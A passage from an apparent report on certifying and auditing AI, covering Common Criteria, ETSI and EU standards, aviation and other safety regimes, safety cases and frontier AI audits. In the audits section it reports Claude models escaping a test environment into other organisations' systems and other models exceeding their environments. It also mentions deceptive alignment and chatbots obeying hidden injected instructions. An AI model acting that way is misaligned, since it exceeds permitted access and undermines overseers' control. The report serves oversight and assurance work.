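| Scope | The vendor draws the boundary in the wrong place | The vendor leaves login to another system, so nobody tests it |
| Conformance to a profile | The product lacks something the profile requires | A device cannot store its own logs |
| Coverage of requirements | The product does not do what its security target states | The vendor claims 12 encryption options and the evaluator finds nine |
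| Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | A record shows that a login failed, but not why |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot vouch for parts it bought | A chip supplier will not document its source of random numbers |
| Test coverage | Evaluators test less where testing is hard | A device gets thorough tests as a server but not as a client |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Researchers defeat a certified PIN terminal with a paperclip |
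| Guidance | The instructions do not lead to the certified configuration | A security setting disappears after a restart |
| Drift | The product changes after certification | A security patch creates an uncertified version |

The paper is more useful for showing how evaluations go wrong than how often, because Patel does not estimate how common each class is and the first-hand evidence comes from one person at one laboratory.

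Seven of the classes result from decisions that product teams can change, for example by running the published tests themselves before they hire a laboratory. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, result from the design of Common Criteria, which limits the search for flaws and certifies a fixed version. These two matter most for AI, because people find a model's weaknesses largely by trying new attacks, and developers replace models often.

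### ETSI's baseline for AI security

The ETSI standard on AI security, EN 304 223, assigns duties to the organisations that build and run AI systems, whereas a protection profile covers a product. The standard draws on the British code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that the 13 principles in the April 2025 version expanded into 72 trackable items.

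Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who put it into use. The energy supplier is a system operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model. Data custodians, who control the data's integrity and access to it, have fewer duties.

Developers must test a system before releasing it, record where public training data came from, and limit access to their programming interfaces to make attacks harder. System operators must run their own tests before deployment, log what users and the system do, and tell users before updating a model. Both must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, so an agent that answers questions about bills should not have access to payroll.

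ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and operators *should* use independent security testers, and developers *should* treat a major update as a new version and test it again. An organisation can therefore conform to the standard without doing either. AI systems *shall* withstand attacks, but the standard sets no pass mark for this. A separate document, ETSI TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformance.

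### The Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike ETSI's voluntary baseline, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, is binding. It will affect a very large share of the hardware and software sold in the EU, according to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most of its duties fall on manufacturers. They must build in security that suits the risks, fix vulnerabilities through software updates, and document how they handle vulnerabilities, as IBF Solutions explains.

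The law covers AI when it is part of such a product. A thermostat with a voice assistant would be covered, including any cloud service the assistant needs to work. A chatbot that customers use only on an energy supplier's website might not be, because the supplier is offering a service rather than selling a product.

The first standard to support the law, EN 40000-1-2, came out on 18 November 2026. It contains general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its use, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. IBF Solutions (2026) reported that the standard and its companion on vocabulary, EN 40000-1-1, had both passed their final vote by early October.

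More than 30 further standards are in preparation, including detailed ones for particular kinds of product. Until those appear, manufacturers can use the first standard to organise their work, but it contains little about specific tests. A standard must be cited in the Official Journal to give a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's announcement does not mention a citation.

Companies that already pay for Common Criteria evaluations want to use them as evidence under the new Cyber Resilience Act. Ten talks at the Rome conference named the Act in their titles, and most were about connecting it with Common Criteria or EUCC.

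### How experts ranked assessment protocols

Gekker and colleagues point out in their July 2026 agenda that the number of security standards for AI is growing faster than the means of checking whether anyone follows them. The agenda also includes a survey of what the field should do first, which began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added more projects at a workshop and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

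The researchers counted a rating of 5 as 100 points, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided average importance by average effort, then divided the result by one more than the number of existing projects with the same aim.

Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems scored 36.8 for importance, ranking eighth, or seventh after the researchers merged two projects on sharing information. Their cost-effectiveness score of 1.74 was the second highest, behind a public library of security resources, but they are missing from the printed top ten for cost-effectiveness because of how the team combined and rebalanced its lists. Writing technical standards for AI security scored almost as high for importance, at 32.5, but only 0.54 for cost-effectiveness.

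The exact ranks deserve little weight, because if one expert had rated assessment protocols 5 instead of 4, their average would have risen by at least six points, enough to move them from eighth place to fourth. The sample came largely from professional networks, and Irregular, which sells such assessments, helped to design the study. RAND, the research organisation that employed several of the authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. The survey is reasonable evidence that people in the field consider assessment methods important and neglected, but it did not examine whether Common Criteria is the right method.

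### Certificates for products that keep changing

The sec-certs database lists a French EAL7 certificate for a Thales product, valid from February 2026 to February 2031. An AI developer might replace the model behind a chatbot a dozen times in those five years.

Frequent updates already make ordinary software hard to certify. When a vendor publishes a security patch, customers have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a patched version without a certificate. Patel notes that if a company releases software every week, a long evaluation certifies a build that is long out of date by the time the certificate is issued. Cloud services are also difficult to certify because the vendor runs the only copy and changes it constantly.

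One reply is delta evaluation, in which the laboratory examines only the changes. Common Criteria has procedures for extending a certificate to minor updates, and a German certifier and a laboratory manager have described their experience with ISO 9569, a newer method for patches. This works if the vendor can show which parts of the product a change affects. In conventional software, a programmer can show that a new menu does not change the refund limit. But retraining can alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can reliably tell from the new weights which behaviours have changed, so the laboratory would have to repeat its tests of the model's behaviour. Automation makes this affordable, but passing the same tests again shows only that the model resists the old attacks.

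Another reply is continuous certification. A certification body could approve the process that produces new versions and test a sample of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Patel discusses both ideas and finds that neither is ready for use. Like a management system certificate, approval of the process is not evidence that a particular model resists manipulation. Gekker and colleagues propose continuous checks that security controls still work, alongside periodic outside audits. For these checks to keep a certificate accurate, someone would also need the power to suspend it as soon as a new version failed.

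Certifying a stable core is more promising for AI agents because it fits Nielson's design. The company would certify the software that enforces limits on refunds and account access, and use delta evaluation when that software changed. It could then replace the model without losing the certificate, provided the certified software did not depend on the model's judgement. An energy supplier could rely on the £50 limit for years, but would need test results for each new model to know how often the chatbot obeys a hidden instruction.

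## Certifying AI as aircraft, cars and medical devices are certified

A Common Criteria laboratory checks the claims a vendor chooses to make about its product. Safety engineers in aviation, car-making, medical devices and nuclear power instead start with the harm a failure could cause, and must produce more evidence when that harm is worse. Some researchers want AI developers to work the same way. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that AI laws, unlike aviation rules, demand acceptable risk without putting a number on it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want developers of frontier models to learn from how these industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

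The main reason to copy these industries is their record. All four run machines that can kill, and most people board an aircraft or accept a pacemaker without a second thought about its software. They organise the work differently, though:

| | Who writes the standard | What evidence | Who approves | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Joint committees of industry and regulators | A safety assessment of the aircraft, plus linked requirements, code and tests | The aviation regulator | State investigators publish the causes; the regulator can order changes or ground the type |
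| Cars | ISO committees | Hazard analysis, tests and a safety case | A public authority in Europe; the manufacturer itself in the United States | The regulator investigates; the manufacturer recalls cars or updates their software |
| Medical devices | ISO and IEC committees | A risk management file, validation and, for riskier devices, usually clinical data | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States; in the EU, a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices | The manufacturer reports serious incidents and corrects or recalls the device |
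| Nuclear power | National regulators, the International Atomic Energy Agency and IEC | A safety case for the particular plant | The nuclear regulator, through a licence | The regulator can shut the plant and make other operators review theirs |

### How DO-178C works

The main standard for software in airliners is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American industry body. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text under another number. U.S. and European regulators accept the standard as a way to show compliance.

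Engineers first list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. The class normally determines the software's design assurance level, which sets how many of the standard's objectives the developer has to meet, from 71 at level A to 26 at level D and none at level E. The probabilities below come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

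| Worst effect of the failure | Guideline per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
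| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Every statement in the code |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D | No coverage of the code |
| None | None | E | Nothing |

Suppose an aircraft must sound an alarm if the pilot applies take-off power while the flaps are up. The developer breaks this into detailed software requirements. Each piece of code must trace to a requirement, and each requirement to the tests that check it. If a reviewer finds code that no requirement explains, the developer must justify it or remove it.

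Coverage checks how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. The alarm code contains one decision with two conditions, that power is high and that flaps are up. At level C, a single test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs the line that sounds the alarm. Level B also needs a test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, the developer has to show that each condition matters separately, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only power high, and only flaps up. Developers write the tests from the requirements, so if some code never runs during testing, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

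Certifying software under the standard does not show that its requirements were right. Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard, but their source for it dates from 2011. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing their noses down. The code largely did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing's delegated role in approving its own designs later drew heavy criticism.

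### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

People who want numerical targets for AI often quote the figure in the first row of the table, 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion flight hours. It applies to a failure of the aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all flight controls. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all the systems on an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

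Engineers use calculations to show that a design meets the target. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely, so they must show that a catastrophe would require more than one part to fail together. If two independent pumps each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in ten billion.

That calculation works for pumps, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. The FAA classes mistakes in requirements, design and code as "errors" rather than failures. Because exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, it lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process whose rigour depends on how severe a malfunction would be. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Nobody has shown by testing that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard does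 not require anyone to. Even for whole systems, the FAA treats the number as a guideline, and meeting it provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

### Neural networks in aircraft

DO-178C fits neural networks badly, and *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains why. The paper is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. A network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can trace one of its weights to a requirement. Test coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100%.

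Aviation's replacement is "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They record how they produced each version of the model, and they test the model on data they kept out of training. They then freeze the model and check that it still performs as well on the aircraft's computer.

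A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International is writing a standard for certifying AI in aviation, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. *SAE International and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition limited to frozen models trained on labelled examples, and to software at level C or below. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the text as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

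The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its wider technical guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and automation with no person present during the operation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into evidence about the neural network.

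The FAA prefers to learn from individual cases. For example, it agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose the function because it was level D and the pilot could ignore the advice. The company had to describe the network and its operating conditions, document the training data and process, and show test results. The FAA is uneasy that ED-324 concentrates on the development process. It wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much small changes in the input affect its output.

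Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will at first refuse neural networks at levels A and B. The aviation industry, which has the best-known software standard, therefore plans at first to keep machine learning out of the functions where a failure would do the most harm.

### Cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software in cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. Unintended full braking on a motorway would rank near the top, and a faulty reversing light near the bottom. At level D, the person who assesses the work must be independent of the department that did it, but can work for the same company.

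A car's camera system can cause an accident even when every component works as designed, for example by mistaking a low orange moon for an amber traffic light. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, a field the industry calls "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they have already been identified. They then try to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and to discover more of the unknown ones, through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads.

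ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for a model, the choice and upkeep of data, testing, monitoring after sale, and the argument, based on all of these, that the system is safe. ISO issued it as a "publicly available specification", which is meant for urgent needs and requires less agreement than a full standard. In 2025 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, on designing and testing automated driving systems.

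No American safety regulation requires any of these standards. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal rules, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which gives it data that chatbot developers do not have to collect. Cruise lost its California permits and recalled the software in 950 vehicles after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

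### Medical devices

The EU and the United States both sort medical devices into risk classes from I to III, although the EU splits class II in two. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) lists stents, pacemakers, heart valves and deep brain stimulators among the highest-risk devices. In the EU, manufacturers generally follow harmonised standards for quality management (ISO 13485) and risk management (ISO 14971). The FDA built ISO 13485 into its own quality rules from February 2026. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market after the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often takes less new clinical evidence than full approval.

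Zanon Diaz and colleagues studied AI that inspects medical devices during manufacture, such as by checking heart valves for flaws. They consider only models that stay fixed after deployment, because manufacturers must revalidate inspection software after any change. For a high-risk inspection, a manufacturer typically aims for 95% confidence that the method is right at least 99% of the time, which requires testing about 300 items without missing a defect. Good factories produce few defective valves, so engineers may have to make artificial ones. The results then depend on how well the artificial flaws resemble real ones, just as the results of a chatbot security test depend on how well the test attacks resemble real attacks.

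The FDA can approve some updates to the AI in medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and it finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. For example, the plan for a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might state that the company will retrain it on images from new scanners, which data it will use, and that each new version must find at least as many collapsed lungs as the last without more false alarms. The plan must also assess the risks of the changes. If the FDA approves it, the company can release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application, but it would need a new application for a version that also diagnosed tumours.

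Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes that a provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. In both systems, the regulator approves a procedure and a set of limits, and the company carries out the tests. This partly solves the problem that frequent updates cause for Common Criteria certificates, as long as the device has one job and the company knows how to measure whether the device still does that job.

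### Nuclear power

Nuclear licensing makes the operator responsible for arguing that its plant is safe. In Britain, a company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation for each site, and each licence comes with 36 standard conditions. The operator has to write a safety case for its plant and keep it up to date from design to decommissioning. The regulator examines the argument and can withhold permission for important steps. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries, including defence and healthcare, adopted them later.

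British law requires the operator of a nuclear plant to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Operators are also expected to act on what they learn after they are licensed. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, European regulators made the operators of all the EU's nuclear power plants reassess how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods and loss of power.

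The nuclear industry has been slower than aviation or car-making to write standards for machine learning. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI. They advised companies to think first about how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI would have. By these criteria, an assistant that searches maintenance records raises few difficulties, but nobody yet knows how to write the safety case that an AI controlling a reactor would need.

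### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl's proposal, published in April 2026, has two stages. First, a public authority decides how often a system may fail and which variations in its input it must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects a political judgement about how many accidents are tolerable. Second, a statistical test determines whether the system meets the authority's requirements. The tester must be able to run the model but does not need access to its weights.

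The test uses an existing method called RoMA. For a network that recognises pedestrians, it works like this:

1. The tester takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies at random.
2. The network processes each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, the tester applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
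4. From the curve, the tester calculates how likely it is that a random alteration would make the network choose a wrong answer.

An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the limit. After an update, the tester repeats the procedure with the same limit and variations.

The best evidence for RoMA comes from small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, for which researchers could calculate the exact answer. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of that answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When researchers tested language models on sentences with typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, without which RoMA offers no formal guarantee. Its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact result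 in the reported cases.

The paper's main example is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It explains how to divide that limit among glare, scratches and sensor noise, but it reports no number of pictures, failure rate or pass/fail result for a real system. Showing that a system meets the limit also looks infeasible. An error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹, and at the 99% confidence the paper mentions, a tester would need more than two billion billion pictures to shrink gRoMA's margin to that size. A probability of 10⁻⁹ is also about six standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, and checking a few thousand scores can hardly show whether the curve still fits that far out.

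These difficulties come from applying aviation's target for a whole system directly to one learned component, which aviation does not do with software. A braking system could have a much looser limit on its camera's mistakes if an independent radar would catch most of them.

A second weakness, whatever limit is chosen, is that the test starts only from pictures the network already classifies correctly. If the network fails to recognise every pedestrian in a wheelchair, those pictures never enter the calculation, so a certificate would also need a separate test of accuracy. Levy and Perl also deliberately exclude malicious attacks and treat failures as random, as aviation does. The most useful part of their proposal is its first stage, which requires an authority to state publicly how much risk it accepts before anyone runs a test. The draft European standard on risk management leaves that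 decision to the provider.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases have already spread to frontier AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, argued in March 2026 that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method.

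AI researchers justify safety cases largely by their success in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails unless the researchers also use the techniques that made safety cases work there. The largest omission they find concerns timing. Most safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not find dangerous abilities or behaviour. In aviation, the argument starts with the design. Engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of their evidence.

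Feakins and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose hazards. One influential paper on AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask when a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard under this definition, and who decides. A safety engineer would record the wrong goal as a hazard from the start, then estimate how likely and severe the harm could be.

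One example starts with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and splits it into two parts, one for each of two hazardous events. The first event is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which the model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. The developer has to present evidence on each from development, deployment and the period after release. To address the weapons risk, the developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, add further safeguards and monitor the model's use. Someone with the authority to decide then accepts the remaining risk or orders more work.

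The criticism of timing is persuasive, because a developer that waits until release to write its safety case has already made its most important choices and has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the model is safe. But evidence from development helps only if developers know how their choices affect the model. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker spar strengthens a wing. An AI developer that filters its training data can measure the effect on some dangerous abilities, but it cannot calculate the effect on everything else the model does. Feakins and colleagues use published research as the evidence in their example, not records from a particular model, so it is unclear whether any developer could complete the argument.

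ALARP also works poorly for the worst AI risks. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model has even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it seems to make it worse. If the harm is infinite, no precaution is grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never release the model. To use ALARP, a regulator would have to assign finite values to both the harm and its probability, and people disagree about the probability by several orders of magnitude.

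A thorough method does not guarantee an honest argument either. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger, and the official review found that the writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

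### Which practices carry over

Aircraft, cars, medical devices and reactors have specifications, limited operating conditions and long records of incidents. A camera that detects pedestrians and a program that reads X-rays come close to having all three. An energy supplier's billing chatbot has them only in part, and a general-purpose model hardly has them at all.

Tracing code to requirements requires a specification and readable code, and measuring code coverage requires a program in which different inputs take different paths. Neither method works for a language model, although both still work for the ordinary software around it. Estimating numerical failure rates requires limited operating conditions and good records. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for use in safety calculations, such as 4 in 100 million flights for a fire in a cargo compartment. No one has a comparable table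 for what people type into a chatbot. Even with one, small changes in input would matter a great deal. Levy and Perl cite a study in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after minor changes of format.

Attackers make failure rates even less reliable as a measure of safety. The FAA's definition of an external event, such as lightning or a bird strike, excludes sabotage. A failure rate describes what happens when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can search for the one email in a million that causes a failure and send it repeatedly. Backups also help much less against attacks. Two pumps rarely fail by chance in the same hour, but a malicious email that works on one copy of a model will probably work on another.

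These industries address deliberate attacks mostly in standards separate from their safety standards. Aviation has DO-326 and its companions, and cars have ISO/SAE 21434. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise left information security out of the first edition of ED-324, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on it. The separation is reasonable when an attacker first has to break into the aircraft's systems. It makes less sense for a chatbot that accepts text from anyone, because an attacker can use the same input as ordinary users.

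Several practices work without any of these conditions. The most useful is to require stronger evidence of safety where a failure could do more harm. At the energy supplier, a chatbot that misquotes a tariff causes a minor problem, but one that reassures a customer who smells gas could cause deaths. The supplier could have ordinary software check messages for mentions of gas and show the emergency number before the model replies. It would test that software far more thoroughly than the chatbot's small talk. Collins and the FAA followed the same reasoning when they started with advice that a pilot can ignore.

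Companies can also keep a log of hazards, record which data produced which version of a model, and make a named person responsible for accepting each remaining risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already connects practice in safety-critical industries with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers assign separate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. Plans for approved updates carry over to AI to the extent that a developer can state what must not get worse, which is easy for refund limits but hard for a model's general judgement.

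Independent investigation of accidents may be the practice most worth copying, because it can begin without reliable failure data and produces that data over time. Like AI today, aviation started without reliable failure rates. It built them up over decades as investigators collected wreckage, published causes and made the whole industry change its designs. EASA (2026) wants authorities to ask how an operator will detect declining performance, misuse and cyber threats after an AI system enters service. Few countries, if any, have a body that can demand an AI developer's records after a serious failure and publish what went wrong.

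## Independent audits of AI developers

In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had gone beyond their intended environment. These failures happened in the companies' own testing operations, which an assessor examining only the finished chatbots would have had no reason to inspect.

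Supporters of independent audits argue that outsiders should assess the developer as well as the model. The audits they propose would go further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Auditors would use the company's unpublished material to check whether its statements about safety are true.

### What a frontier AI audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper defines a frontier system as a general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

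The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a research institute that promotes these audits. Several others work for organisations that test or insure AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, and could gain work if such audits become more common.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal or writing faulty code; information security, which covers the theft of a model or of users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

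Checking whether a developer's claim is true is a separate job from evaluating the practice it describes, because a true claim can describe a poor practice. For example, a developer might state that it screens every request to its model for attempts to make biological weapons. To check the claim, the auditor finds out whether the screening software runs on all traffic, including requests from business customers. To evaluate the practice, the auditor asks how many dangerous requests the software misses, who can switch it off and what staff do after an alert.

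Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. In their example, a company's public model could pass every test while employees use an internal version without any screening. The audits they propose would therefore cover software, computing hardware, governance, and models used only inside the company.

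### The four assurance levels

Some audits justify more confidence than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A good deal of what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system, over a limited period | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
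| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not even the company's honesty | The same, with continuous checks that can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

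For the developer that screens for biological weapons, the levels might work as follows. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks sending the model dangerous requests and reads some internal documents, but accepts the company's word that customers use the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor also reads incident records, interviews the staff who handle alerts and asks which models employees use. At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the company's list of models with records taken directly from its servers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had doctored those records or trained an undeclared model in another data centre. Governments would want that level of confidence before relying on an AI treaty.

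The AALs resemble the evaluation assurance levels of Common Criteria, but improve on them by requiring the auditor to examine more of the company at higher levels, as well as check the same claims more deeply. But an individual audit may concentrate on one field, so a buyer learns little about misuse from an AAL-2 audit of information security.

Both recommended levels leave room for deception. Until AAL-3 and AAL-4 become feasible, an audit is good evidence about a careless or overly optimistic company, but much weaker evidence about one that sets out to mislead its auditor. The proposal acknowledges this and calls on governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and pilots at the higher levels.

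### Access and confidentiality

An auditor might need access to a model's internals, records of its training, minutes of safety decisions, and figures on how the company divides its computing power among projects. The computing figures can show whether the company has left a large training run out of its disclosures. Auditors would also interview staff. Their access would depend on the audit's scope and level.

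Developers have good reasons to be nervous about sharing sensitive material with auditors, since a model's weights are very valuable to a competitor and a list of its weaknesses is just as valuable to an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting a safeguard from other industries, in which a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. This keeps the material secret, but the auditor has to trust the system's output, which is awkward if the system belongs to the company under audit.

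Company executives, the board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full audit report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Each report would state its scope, level, conclusions and reasoning.

Audit reports would also expire. A finding about the screening software, for example, might lapse automatically if the company replaced the model or the filter, until someone checked again. Slow-changing subjects such as governance would get a periodic in-depth review, with an extra one after a new release or a serious incident, while software would monitor fast-changing parts continuously. This handles frequent updates better than a five-year product certificate, provided that someone outside the company learns of the change.

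### What the proposal takes from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI developers on behalf of the customers, insurers and governments that depend on those developers, much as accountants examine a company's books for investors who cannot inspect them themselves.

The proposal also borrows rules that keep accountants honest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor, and people would have to wait for a period before moving between developers and audit firms. It also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.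 Developers would presumably pay for most audits, as listed companies do. Because payment can affect an auditor's judgement, the proposal calls for an urgent search for alternatives.

AI audits resemble financial audits more in their institutions than in their methods. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds, and can apply accounting rules that took decades to settle. An AI auditor has no comparable third party to confirm that a model would refuse an attacker. Even with these advantages, financial auditors miss large frauds. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after its auditor had for years approved accounts that included €1.9 billion that probably never existed.

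### Minimum conditions for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, launched AEF-1 in late 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency.

Evaluators usually negotiate the terms of an assessment privately with each developer, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see them. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. An evaluator that gets three days with an early version of a model, and needs permission to publish, may do honest work and still give readers the wrong impression. Shared minimum conditions help because a small evaluator that refuses bad terms on its own will probably lose the contract to another firm.

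AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for how evaluators work, but it does not set how safe a model has to be. Two evaluators could both meet its conditions and choose tests of very different difficulty. It therefore complements the assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can trust a conclusion. A technical standard would still have to provide the pass mark.

### A prototype and two pilots

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that outsiders can already use on ordinary AI systems. They prefer the word "assurance" to "audit". To them, an audit looks back at results and finds fault, while assurance also examines the process that produced the results, can begin during development and is meant to help the developer improve. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean something closer to this kind of assurance.

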